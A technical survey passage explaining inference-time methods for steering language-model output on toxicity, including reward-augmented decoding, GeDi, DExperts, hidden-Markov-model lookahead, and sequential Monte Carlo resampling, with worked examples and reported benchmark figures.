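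Nobody can compute the exact value for a real language model. The value follows a simple recursion, since $e^{V}$ for any unfinished text is the average of $e^{V}$ one token later. (*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) gives a more general recursion that also raises the model's probabilities to a power.) But the calculation has to start from all the finished texts and work backwards, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. Practical methods therefore approximate the value, and their errors can build up over a long text.

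Rohatgi and colleagues show this by adding a small error to the toy example. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a, the program picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This hardly matters over 20 letters, but over 1,000 it gives an average of 524 a's instead of 500, a shift of one and a half standard deviations. An estimate that lags one token behind is worse, because it gives every candidate the same value and so doesn't steer the choice. Something similar could happen with toxicity if a scorer recognised an insult only from the words that follow it. Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the program erase tokens as well as add them, and prove that this limits the build-up of errors. Their experiments cover tasks such as matching brackets and writing Python test cases, but not toxicity.

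### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, train a small model to predict the final score from the text so far. They start from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The training data are 2 million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. For a comment of $l$ tokens with the true score $\hat r$, the loss compares that score with the prediction $r_t$ after every token:

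$$L=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t-\hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

The factor $t$ gives later predictions more weight, which makes sense because the first few words give little information about the whole comment. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so the model learns to predict the average score of comments that begin with the same words. In the toxicity experiments, the reward runs from 0 to 1 and is high for inoffensive text.

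To choose a token, the program takes these steps:

1. The main language model computes its logits, and the program keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
2. The program appends each of these tokens to the text so far, which gives $k$ candidate texts.
3. The reward model scores every candidate text.
4. The program multiplies each reward by a number $\beta$ and adds the result to that token's logit.
5. It applies the softmax to the $k$ new logits and draws a token.

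Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, adding $\beta$ times the reward to a token's logit multiplies its probability by $e^{\beta\times\text{reward}}$ before rescaling. The method therefore uses $\beta$ times the predicted reward in place of the value function.

Scoring $k$ candidates at every step would be slow if the reward model had to reprocess the whole text each time. Deng and Raffel avoid this with a reward model that processes text strictly from left to right. Its internal results for earlier tokens don't change when a new token arrives, so the program can store them and process only the new token. For a text of $m$ tokens, this reduces the work from the order of $km^2$ token evaluations to the order of $km$.

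Here is one choice with invented numbers. The text so far is "Our new neighbour is a complete", and $k$ is 4.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Reward | Probability at β = 5 | Probability at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mystery | 40% | 0.95 | 57% | 54% |
| idiot | 30% | 0.15 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| stranger | 20% | 0.93 | 26% | 10% |
| gentleman | 10% | 0.97 | 16% | 36% |

At $\beta=5$ the insult becomes very unlikely, while the other three words keep roughly their original proportions. At $\beta=50$ even tiny differences in reward matter, so "gentleman" becomes much more likely than "stranger", though both are harmless and the model originally gave "stranger" twice the probability.

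Suppose a larger $k$ admits a fifth candidate, "sonnet", with a probability of only 0.1% but a reward of 0.99. The program would choose it about 1% of the time at $\beta=50$ and 34% at $\beta=200$. The limit of $k$ tokens excludes most words this unlikely, but raising $k$ admits more of them, and a high reward can then lead the program to choose them even if they make little sense. Deng and Raffel explain the loss of fluency in their results the same way.

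The method was tested by steering GPT-2 Large away from toxicity on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations for each prompt. Without the reward, the model had a toxicity probability of 0.257 and a perplexity of 11.31, measured with GPT-2 XL. The table shows the results with the reward.

| β | Toxicity probability, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Toxicity probability, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
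|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.076 | 12.54 | 0.069 | 16.86 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 13.06 | 0.011 | 17.62 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 13.70 | 0.004 | 18.97 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 19.97 | 0.001 | 32.84 |

With $k=20$ and $\beta=50$, toxicity probability falls from 0.257 to 0.014 while perplexity rises from 11.31 to 13.06. Increasing $k$ to 50 barely lowers toxicity further but raises perplexity to 17.62. It also makes the texts somewhat more varied, as measured by a count of distinct word pairs.

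Some of the increase in perplexity probably comes from the sampling rule and not from the reward. Perplexity is already 12.54 at $\beta=10$, and making the reward five times as strong adds only 0.5. Deng and Raffel don't report results for $\beta=0$, which would separate the two effects. The reward clearly harms fluency at $\beta=300$, but by then there's almost no toxicity left to remove.

The method worked less well on LLaMA, a family of larger models from Meta. With $k=20$ and $\beta=50$, the 65-billion-parameter version's toxicity probability fell from 0.215 to 0.108, and its perplexity rose from 10.42 to 11.56. Raising $\beta$ to 500 lowered toxicity probability to 0.019 but increased perplexity to 28.64. Deng and Raffel suspect that the reward model gave distorted scores because LLaMA splits text into tokens differently from GPT-2. If so, each family of language models may need its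 own reward model.

The amount of extra computation depends on the relative sizes of the two models. At $k=20$, the small reward model processes 20 candidate tokens for every token the main model generates. Deng and Raffel estimate that this multiplies the computation needed for generation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large, making it about the same as best-of-N with three or four draws. For the largest LLaMA model, it adds only about 3%.

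### Choosing a passage at a time

The program can also choose a whole passage at a time. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes sampling $K$ possible continuations of $M$ tokens each, scoring the text so far with each one added, and keeping the continuation that scores highest. The process then repeats from the end of the chosen passage until the text is complete.

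The scores come from a prefix scorer, which predicts the reward of the finished text. One way to train it is to have the language model complete many texts and fit the scorer to the rewards of those completions. Deng and Raffel fit their scorer to human comments instead, so it estimates the reward if people continued the text, whereas the value function is the expected reward if this particular model continued it. The other way is to train the scorer so that its prediction for an unfinished text matches the average of its own predictions one token later, and its prediction for a finished text matches the true reward. This method can learn from texts that the model didn't write.

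Both procedures estimate the average reward, $\mathbb{E}[r]$, which differs slightly from the value function above. Suppose that after one word, half of the completions earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, while after another word all of them earn 0.5. The average reward is the same, so a program that uses it would treat the two words equally. At $\lambda=5$, the exact value function favours the first word by a factor of about six, because later choices can still steer towards the good completions. Mudgal and colleagues prove that using the average reward is optimal for a different objective, which weighs the expected gain from each token against how far that single choice departs from the model. The distinction matters less when the program picks the passage with the highest score.

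When the block length $M$ is 1, the program chooses among $K$ sampled tokens at every step. When $M$ is at least as long as the whole text, the method is best-of-N with $N=K$. For values in between, the program chooses several times per text. With four blocks and $K=4$, it can make a given text up to $4^4=256$ times as likely as it was under the original model. Best-of-4 requires about the same amount of generation but can make a text at most four times as likely.

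The text can also drift further from what the model would normally write. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence by applying the best-of-N bound to each block:

$$\left(\ln K-\frac{K-1}{K}\right)\left\lceil\frac{L}{M}\right\rceil$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets round the number of blocks up. For a text of 128 tokens and $K=4$, the bound is 0.64 nats with a single block and 2.5 nats with 32-token blocks. With one-token blocks, it is 81 nats, which hardly limits how strange the text could become.

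The experiments used small versions of PaLM 2, a language model from Google, and rewarded long replies, helpful and harmless replies, and good summaries. None of these rewards measured toxicity specifically. When the reward was length, choosing among six blocks at a time gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50, provided the scorer had learned from its own predictions one token later. The scorer fitted directly to the final rewards did much worse at choosing blocks. Mudgal and colleagues suspect this was because its length predictions were much noisier, even for finished replies. A program can measure length exactly by counting tokens, whereas a toxicity reward comes from a classifier that makes mistakes.

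When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger language model judged the replies. Choosing by block improved the replies much more than reweighting single tokens, but neither matched best-of-N at the same divergence. Longer blocks, up to the 32 tokens tested, generally gave a better trade-off, probably because scores for unfinished text are less reliable and longer blocks use them less often. Even on complete replies, the prefix scorers agreed with human preferences only 63% of the time on test data, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

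Even when quality is similar, choosing by block has an advantage over best-of-N because the program can show the user each passage as soon as it has chosen it, instead of waiting for $K$ complete texts. However, it can't take a passage back if the text later turns out badly.

### Guidance from auxiliary language models

A reward model has to process each candidate token separately, so Deng and Raffel consider only the top $k$. But a language model gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. Two earlier methods, GeDi and DExperts, use these probabilities to compare how likely each token is in toxic and in non-toxic text.

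Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, train one smaller language model that can write in either of two styles, depending on a label at the start of the text. For detoxification, the labels are non-toxic ($c$) and toxic ($\bar c$). The program runs this model twice at each step, once with each label, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the text so far belongs to the non-toxic class:

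$$P(c\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{P(c)\,P(x_{\le t}\mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{\le t}\mid c)+P(\bar c)\,P(x_{\le t}\mid \bar c)}$$

If the two classes have been equally likely up to now, and a candidate token has a probability of 2% in non-toxic text and 8% in toxic text, the probability that the text is non-toxic with that token added is 20%. The program raises this number to a power greater than 1 and multiplies it by the main model's probability for the token. It then drops some of the candidates that look most toxic. In practice, Krause and colleagues also adjust the formula for text length. An ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of the 20,000 or more tokens in a typical vocabulary, while GeDi needs two passes in total. Guiding the largest GPT-2 this way took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.1 for PPLM.

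Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models. They fine-tune an "expert" on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 toxic ones. The program adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model, which has this effect on the probabilities:

$$\tilde p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p^{+}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p^{-}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

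Here $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2, so if a token is three times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, its probability falls by a factor of nine relative to a token that is equally likely under both. To protect fluency, the program first restricts the choice to the main model's nucleus, so the two auxiliary models can only reorder words that were already plausible.

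On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.520 to 0.128 but raised perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41. GeDi reached a toxicity probability of 0.217 with a perplexity of 60.03. Liu and colleagues found that about 650 toxic comments were enough to train an anti-expert that reduced toxicity as much as GeDi did, so building one for a narrower definition of harmful text would be feasible.

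These toxicity figures depend heavily on when the outputs were scored, because the Perspective API changes over time. Deng and Raffel rescored the outputs in mid-2023 and got toxicity probabilities of 0.021 for DExperts and 0.055 for GeDi. On that scale, Reward-Augmented Decoding's 0.014 is only a modest improvement on DExperts. Deng and Raffel didn't recompute the older methods' perplexities, which match those Liu and colleagues had published with a baseline of 25.45. Deng and Raffel's own baseline is 11.31, so comparing the older methods with it makes them look less fluent than they were.

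### Calculating the future with a hidden Markov model

The methods so far learn to predict how a text will turn out. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) instead replaces the language model with a much simpler one when looking ahead, which makes it possible to calculate the average over all possible continuations exactly.

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model, which is in one of a fixed number of hidden states at each position. Each state has its own probabilities for the current token and for the next state. Given the current state, earlier words don't affect the probabilities of later ones. A hidden Markov model generates poor text, but it has far fewer possibilities to track. Weng and colleagues train it once for each language model, on up to 10 million texts generated by that language model.

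They also need a very simple classifier. Theirs gives every token $x$ in the vocabulary a fixed weight $w(x)$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text to get a non-toxicity score. An obscenity has a low weight, so a single one can lower the whole text's score.

With these two simplifications, the program can work backwards from the end of the text. Let $B_t(z)$ be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position $t$, given the hidden state $z$ at that position. At the last position $n$ there are no more tokens, so $B_n(z)=1$. For earlier positions:

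$$B_t(z)=\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid z)\,B_{t+1}(z')\sum_{x}p(x\mid z')\,w(x)$$

The program computes these numbers once, before generating any text, and reuses them for every prompt. For each candidate token, it computes how likely each hidden state would be after that token and averages $B_t(z)$ under those probabilities. It multiplies the result by the weights of the tokens already in the text and by the language model's probability for the candidate. This is token choice by the value function, except that the possible continuations come from the hidden Markov model. The corresponding reward is the logarithm of the classifier's score, with $\lambda=1$.

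Suppose there are only two hidden states, calm and heated, and the state never changes. Tokens have an average weight of 0.99 in the calm state and 0.80 in the heated state. Over the next ten tokens, the expected product of the weights is 0.90 in the calm state and 0.11 in the heated state. If one candidate word leaves a 90% chance of the calm state and another leaves a 50% chance, their expected scores are 0.82 and 0.51. The program therefore lowers the second word's probability relative to the first's by a factor of about 1.6, even if neither word is offensive.

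On 10,000 prompts, TRACE reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026, while perplexity rose from 25.57 to 27.51. Exaggerating the differences between candidates lowered toxicity probability further, to 0.016, but raised perplexity to 29.83. On the newer Gemma 2B, TRACE reduced toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.02, while perplexity rose from 15.75 to 17.68. Generation took about 10% longer. Once the hidden Markov model is built, adapting TRACE to a new attribute means fitting new token weights, which takes around ten seconds.

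Fixed token weights measure toxicity crudely, since a word counts the same in an insult as in a news report. Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers predicted the scores clearly better. But they argue that exact lookahead with a simple classifier can match or beat rough lookahead with a good one, because TRACE did better than GeDi and other methods with neural scorers. That comparison is weak evidence because several of the competing results come from older papers. DExperts, for example, is listed at 0.128 but scores 0.021 with the later version of the Perspective API. Mixing old and new scores even makes PPLM, at 0.518, look twice as toxic as the unmodified model.

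The hidden Markov model has a more basic weakness, which is that it retains very little of the preceding text. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*. In their example, replacing "coach" with "employee" in "they fired the coach after just one" barely changes the predicted next words, though "season" should become much less likely. All information about the past has to pass through the hidden state, so a model with 4,096 states can carry at most 12 bits of it.

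Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA) uses the language model to encode the text so far and the hidden Markov model only to predict what follows. The language model already computes a detailed internal summary of the text at each step. A single added layer converts this summary into probabilities for the hidden states, and a quick update then accounts for each candidate token without running the language model again. Because the hidden Markov model stays fixed, the program can still do all the backward calculations in advance. The added layer cuts the lookahead model's perplexity on the next token by 60%.

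On GPT-2 Large, LTLA reduced toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015, while perplexity rose from 25.57 to 29.81. (The paper's full results label the first pair as a probability, but its main text calls them average toxicity in one place and maximum toxicity in another.) Generation took 14% longer than with the unmodified model. LTLA improved very little on the ordinary hidden Markov model, which had already reached 0.016 with a perplexity of 29.83. Expected maximum toxicity fell slightly more, from 0.163 to 0.152. Better prediction of future text may not help much when the classifier only multiplies fixed token weights. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also fitted those weights to RealToxicityPrompts, whose scores come from the Perspective API, and used the same API for evaluation, so the result lacks the independent check that Welbl and colleagues built into their filter.

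Most of these experiments stop after 20 tokens, so errors have little time to build up. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tried continuations of 1,000 tokens, with the program looking 128 tokens ahead. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, and perplexity barely changed, at 13.65 compared with 13.74 for the unmodified model.

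## How does resampling unfinished texts work?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of algorithms from computational statistics, develops several unfinished texts, called particles, side by side. Every so often, the program drops the poor ones and replaces them with copies of the promising ones. This lets it discard a bad text before finishing it, whereas best-of-N generates every text in full before rejecting any, and a program that steers a single text can't undo a bad choice.

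### The algorithm

The program needs an estimate $\hat V$ of the value function. With $N$ particles, it takes these steps:

1. Start $N$ particles from the same prompt, all with the same estimated value.
2. Extend each particle by drawing its next token from the language model.
3. Give each particle a weight that depends on how much its estimated value has just changed:

$$w_t=\exp\left(\hat V(x_{\le t})-\hat V(x_{<t})\right)$$

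4. Resample the set by drawing $N$ times from it, with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. A particle with a high weight will often appear several times in the new set, and one with a low weight will often disappear.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every text is complete. For a complete text, use $\lambda r(x)$ in place of the estimate.
6. Return one of the finished texts, drawn in proportion to the final weights.

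The weight uses the change in value because earlier rounds of resampling already accounted for the earlier value. Suppose a text starts with an estimated value of 0, its estimates after three passages are −1, −0.2 and −2, and its final $\lambda r(x)$ is −1.5. The changes are −1, +0.8, −1.8 and +0.5, which add up to −1.5. The intermediate estimates cancel, so the weights multiply to $\exp(\lambda r(x))$ even if the estimates are inaccurate.

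The product must take this form because the model generates the text $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and the reward-tilted distribution is proportional to $p(x)\exp(\lambda r(x))$. With any other product, the program would target a different distribution, and adding particles would not fix that. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) point out that an algorithm in a recent tutorial on diffusion models makes this mistake by weighting each particle by its current value without dividing by the previous one. In the example above, the exponents would then add up to −4.7, and the text would still be penalized for a bad passage after recovering from it.

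Singhal and colleagues note that many different sets of weights have the right product. The simplest has a weight of 1 at every step except the last, where the weight is $\exp(\lambda r(x))$, and is equivalent to importance resampling on finished texts. SMC improves on importance resampling only if the earlier weights contain some information about how the text will end.

The program can also draw tokens from a distribution $q$ other than the model's own, for example one that favours safe words. It then multiplies each weight by $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})/q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ to correct for the difference. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) recommends a $q$ as close to the target distribution as possible, because the weights then vary less.

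### What convergence promises

Under mild conditions, the distribution of the returned text approaches the reward-tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. This holds even if the value estimates are poor, but the program then needs more particles.

We can't tell from the theorem how good the result is with four or eight particles. With one particle, there is nothing to choose between, so the output is the model's own. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, cite a result for importance sampling, where selection happens only at the end. The number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution sampled from. A divergence of 3 nats requires about 20 samples, and 7 nats about 1,100. Resampling along the way can reduce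 these numbers a lot by splitting one large shift into many small ones, but only when the early scores are informative.

### Effective sample size and degeneracy

Suppose a program is about to resample for the first time, and its four particles have estimated rewards of −2, −1, −0.5 and −3. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a text is non-toxic, these rewards correspond to probabilities of about 14%, 37%, 61% and 5%. The table shows each particle's share of the total weight and how many copies it would get on average.

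| Reward | Share at λ = 1 | Copies at λ = 1 | Share at λ = 10 | Copies at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.5 | under 0.001 | 0.0 |
| −1 | 0.32 | 1.3 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| −0.5 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 0.993 | 3.97 |
| −3 | 0.04 | 0.2 | under 0.001 | 0.0 |

The effective sample size summarises how evenly the weight is spread:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals $N$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is 2.6 at $\lambda=1$ and 1.01 at $\lambda=10$, where there is a 97% chance that all four new particles are copies of the same text.

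This concentration of weight is called degeneracy, and it causes problems with or without resampling. A program that doesn't resample keeps extending three texts that have almost no chance of becoming the output. Resampling replaces them with copies of the best text, so the computation goes into extending that text instead, but the program loses variety. The four copies will diverge again because the model draws their next tokens at random, but they all keep the same opening. If the program makes the copies at the last step, it returns four identical texts.

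The effective sample size doesn't detect this loss of variety. Resampling makes all the weights equal again, so the measure goes back to 4 even if only one distinct text is left. Lost variety could also distort toxicity metrics. The RealToxicityPrompts protocol takes the most toxic of 25 continuations, and the most toxic of 25 near-copies from one run would usually be less toxic than the most toxic of 25 independent texts, so a fair test needs a separate run for each continuation.

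Resampling also adds noise. At $\lambda=1$, the best of the four texts has a 5% chance of vanishing by chance alone, and on average only 2.3 of the four texts survive. Loula and colleagues therefore resample only when the effective sample size drops below a threshold, for example a third of $N$. Otherwise each particle keeps its weight, which the program multiplies by the weight from the next step. With four particles the threshold would be 1.33, so the program would resample at $\lambda=10$ but not at $\lambda=1$. This avoids unnecessary resampling but can't prevent a collapse when $\lambda$ is large and one text has a much higher weight than the rest.

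Lew and colleagues resample without replacement, so their program never picks the same candidate twice. The program makes $K$ copies of every unfinished particle and extends each copy independently. With four particles and $K=3$, this gives twelve candidates, from which the program chooses four. Candidates with very large weights always stay and keep those weights. The program fills the remaining places at random, favouring candidates with higher weights, and gives the ones it picks equal weights, which keeps the method correct on average. The method resembles beam search, a standard way to look for a model's most probable text, but it samples from a distribution instead of maximising probability.

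Copying particles takes little computation because the copies share their opening. Lew and colleagues use a tree to store the language model's internal results for every opening, so the model never processes the same opening twice.

### SMC steering without learned values

Two of the main studies on left-to-right models, by Lew and colleagues and by Loula and colleagues, steered text towards rules that a program can check. They did not test toxicity.

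One of the rules in Lew and colleagues' examples is that no word may have more than five letters. Blocking every token that would break the rule can leave the model stuck. After "The Fed says", for example, it can write "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then be unable to continue naturally, because the next letters are forbidden. SMC uses weights to correct this. If the program draws only from permitted tokens, each particle's weight is the total probability that the unrestricted model gave to those tokens. After "mortg" that total is tiny, so the next resampling will probably replace the particle with a sentence that uses shorter words. SMC would handle a list of banned words the same way.

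This weight accounts for only one token ahead, which is enough to detect a half-finished word but not to predict how an argument will end. Singhal and colleagues note that Lew's team limited rewards to those the program can compute within a fixed window.

Loula and colleagues applied SMC to four tasks: writing Python code for data science, translating questions into database queries, stating the goal of a planning problem, and designing molecules. In every task except the Python one, a fast grammar check restricts the choice of tokens. Slower checks, such as running the unfinished code on a test case, change the weights. With ten particles, small models using SMC beat models more than eight times larger on three of the four tasks.

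The program can wait several tokens before resampling. In the Python task, it waits until each particle has finished a line, since half a line of code often can't run. For toxicity, waiting until the end of each sentence might work similarly.

### Twisted SMC

To look further ahead, Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the twist, the exponential of an unfinished text's value. They compare four ways of training it:

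- Contrastive twist learning, their own method, raises the twist on openings of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on openings that the current twists favour too much.
- A method from reinforcement learning makes the value of each opening consistent with the values one token later.
- SIXO trains a classifier to tell openings of target texts from openings that the model writes normally.
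- FUDGE predicts whether the model's own completions of an opening will have the desired attribute, much as Mudgal and colleagues' first prefix scorer predicts their reward.

The contrastive method needs examples from the target distribution, and these may be very rare. If rejection sampling is too slow to find them, the program generates a batch of texts with the current twists and weights them by their true final rewards. Zhao and colleagues chose a training objective that heavily penalises the twists for missing any part of the target, hoping to stop poor early estimates from eliminating openings that could still lead to good texts.

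The twists can also guide the choice of tokens, just as exact values would. The weight then becomes

$$w_t=\frac{\sum_{x_t}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\exp\hat V(x_{\le t})}{\exp\hat V(x_{<t})}$$

This ratio measures how far the value one token ago was from the average value now. If the estimates were exact, it would always be 1 and resampling would be unnecessary.

### The toxicity experiment and its bounds

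Zhao and colleagues tested twisted SMC by steering towards toxicity. They used the same 33-million-parameter story model and the same opening as Kim and colleagues' later rejection-sampling experiment. They accepted only stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of stories to find one that qualified.

Importance sampling from the unmodified model generally found no qualifying story. SMC that drew from the same model but resampled with learned twists came close to the target distribution, though it needed many particles. When the twists also guided the choice of tokens, it needed orders of magnitude fewer. In that case resampling neither helped nor hurt, presumably because the guided token choices had already brought the samples close to the target. Resampling only when the effective sample size was low gave about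 the same results as resampling at every step.

Zhao and colleagues use the normalising constant $Z$ to judge how close a sampler comes to its target. For a pass/fail reward, $Z$ is the share of texts that pass. SMC estimates $Z$ by averaging the weights at each step and multiplying the averages. The estimate $\hat Z$ is right on average for any number of particles, but the average of its logarithm is at or below $\ln Z$. This shortfall limits how far the distribution of returned texts can be from the target.

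Because $Z$ is not known exactly, an upper bound on $\ln Z$ is also needed. To get one, the program takes a single exact sample from the target and runs SMC with that text as one of the particles, keeping it through every resampling. The average of $\ln\hat Z$ from these runs is at or above $\ln Z$. The gap between the two bounds is at least as large as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For example, if one story in 100,000 qualifies, $\ln Z$ is −11.5. Bounds of −11.7 and −11.4 would mean that the two divergences add up to no more than 0.3 nats.

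This check does not test whether the classifier is right, because the target distribution depends on the classifier's scores. It also needs at least one exact sample, which can be hard to get for the rarest targets.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues again steered the model towards toxicity, but with a milder target that multiplies each story's probability by the classifier's toxicity score. They drew texts one at a time, using twists to guide the tokens but no resampling, and compared the results with those of two methods that train a separate model to generate the target texts directly. Lower numbers are better.

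| Method | Divergence from output to target | Divergence from target to output |
|---|---|---|
| Twists, contrastive | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Twists, reinforcement learning | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Twists, SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 |
| Twists, FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 |
| Trained model, DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Trained model, PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |

The first divergence is high when a method produces stories that are rare in the target, and the second is high when it misses kinds of toxic story that the target contains. The contrastive twists did about as well as the trained models. FUDGE may have done worst because the model's own completions rarely turn toxic, which left FUDGE few toxic examples to learn from. The ranking changed on a task of filling in missing text, where exact target samples were available for training and DPG had the lowest divergence in both directions.

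Later work tries to improve the twists in rounds. Kim and colleagues, who also steered the story model towards toxicity, refine the language model between rounds and then learn new twists for it. With the toxicity score raised to the tenth power, the divergence from the target fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round, but only to 7.02 after a second. In tests with 20 to 1,000 particles, the refined models also needed fewer particles to produce stories as toxic as the target's. But this method changes the model's weights, and one of the main attractions of resampling is that it can leave them alone. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which deals with diffusion models, keeps the model fixed and updates only the twists, in limited steps.

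None of these four studies of left-to-right models reports steering away from toxicity. Zhao and colleagues note that changing one sign would reverse the direction of such methods, but that doesn't mean the results would be equally good.

### Early pruning compared with best-of-N

SMC with $N$ particles runs the language model as often as best-of-N with the same $N$, but it needs more scoring. For 20-token texts, best-of-8 calls the classifier 8 times, while SMC with 8 particles needs 160 value estimates if it resamples after every token. The extra scoring may hardly matter with a small value model, but with a large classifier, a fair comparison would have to give best-of-N some extra draws.

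Early pruning helps most when a text can fail at many points and the classifier can detect each failure immediately. Suppose a text has ten sentences, each with an independent 50% chance of being offensive, and a perfect classifier scores every sentence as it appears. Only one text in 1,024 is clean, so best-of-8 returns a clean one 0.8% of the time. SMC with eight particles can drop every text that has just become offensive and copy the clean ones. It fails only if all eight particles become offensive in the same sentence, so it succeeds 96% of the time. With four particles, it succeeds 52% of the time.

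SMC does better because the $N$-fold limit on best-of-N applies to each resampling separately. For the same reason, it can move much further in the wrong direction if the scores are bad, as choosing by passage can.

Loula and colleagues measured the benefit of resampling by comparing SMC with a version that selects only at the end. On three of their tasks, SMC did at least as well with a tenth of the particles. On the fourth, stating planning goals, it did better with a fifth or half as many. The saving on database queries is less impressive than it sounds, because resampling made no significant difference on that task when both methods used ten particles (the scores were 0.620 and 0.618). Extra particles may have helped little on that task.

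Early scores can also eliminate a text that would have ended well. Suppose the program is steering away from toxicity and has four particles that are about equally likely under the model. One opens by quoting an insult to condemn it and gets an estimated value of −3, while the other three get −0.5. That particle has only 2.7% of the weight, so there is a 90% chance that the program drops it. If it would have ended with the best score, say 0 against −0.5 for the others, best-of-4 would have returned it.

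With many particles, SMC corrects this mistake. If 250 of 1,000 particles begin with the quotation, about 27 of them survive the first resampling. When their value rises from −3 to 0, each gets a weight of $e^3$, or about 20, while the other particles get a weight of 1. The survivors then hold 35% of the total weight, as the reward-tilted distribution requires. With four particles, usually none that begin with the quotation survive the first resampling, so SMC can't correct the mistake.

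How often resampling discards a text that would have turned out acceptable depends on whether bad signs are permanent. Later lines can't fix code that has already crashed on a test case, so Loula and colleagues can discard it safely. Toxicity is only partly permanent. A slur stays in the text, but later sentences can change how a reader or a classifier interprets an angry or quoted remark. Resampling can also make the opposite error, making several copies of a polite opening that then turns abusive. Resampling later or less often reduces both risks but saves less computation.

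How well best-of-N works also depends on the direction of steering. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) found that steering away from toxicity with best-of-N cut the toxicity probability from 37% to 3%, which leaves little for a more elaborate method to improve. Steering towards toxicity on non-toxic prompts raised the probability only from 10% to 37%. SMC therefore probably helps most with rare targets and the worst prompts.

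Diffusion language models make early scoring easier in one respect, because at every step they can produce a rough guess at the whole finished text. Singhal and colleagues point out that an ordinary toxicity classifier can score that guess without any learned twists.

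## What happened when resampling was tested on diffusion language models?

In the main tests on diffusion language models, resampling produced rare toxic text far more often than best-of-N did with the same number of particles. Most of these tests steered the model towards toxicity, and most used small models. They are good evidence that resampling can find outputs a model rarely produces, but weaker evidence that it can make a model's writing less toxic.

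### How a diffusion language model fills in a text

Several of the studies use the masked diffusion language model (MDLM), which has 170 million parameters. It starts with a mask symbol in every position after the prompt. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at all masked positions at once. The program chooses some of those positions at random, draws a token for each, and leaves the rest masked. With an even schedule, it fills each remaining mask with probability $1/s$ when $s$ steps are left, so a 100-token text written in 50 steps gains about two tokens per step. The model can use words on both sides of a gap, but a token normally stays once the program has placed it.

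SSD-LM, the other small model in these tests, has 355 million parameters and works with continuous numbers instead of masks. It starts from random noise in place of the logits and removes the noise over several hundred steps.

Both models predict the whole text at every step. With MDLM, the program can draw a token for every remaining mask to get a complete text, which an ordinary toxicity classifier can score before the program discards it. Drawing these tokens requires only the probabilities that the program has to compute anyway for the next step. A left-to-right model would have to generate the rest of the text to allow the same check.

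Early guesses are often poor because the program draws each missing token independently, so the words may not fit together. If the model gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" a probability of 50% each, independent draws produce a mismatched pair half the time. Once the program has filled one of the two positions, the model predicts the other from it, and the mismatch disappears. Scores become more reliable as the text fills up.

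### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues use these guesses for SMC in a method they call Feynman–Kac steering, after a family of interacting-particle methods for simulating rare events. The program develops several particles, and at chosen steps it scores their guessed texts and resamples. The user has to decide how to turn the guesses into intermediate rewards and those rewards into weights (called potentials in the paper).

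The simplest intermediate reward is the off-the-shelf classifier's score for one guess. A single guess can be misleading, so the program can instead draw $m$ guesses from the same unfinished text $x_t$ and average them:

$$\hat r(x_t)=\ln\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\left(r(\hat x^{(j)})\right)$$

Here $\hat x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th guess at the finished text. More guesses mean more classifier calls.

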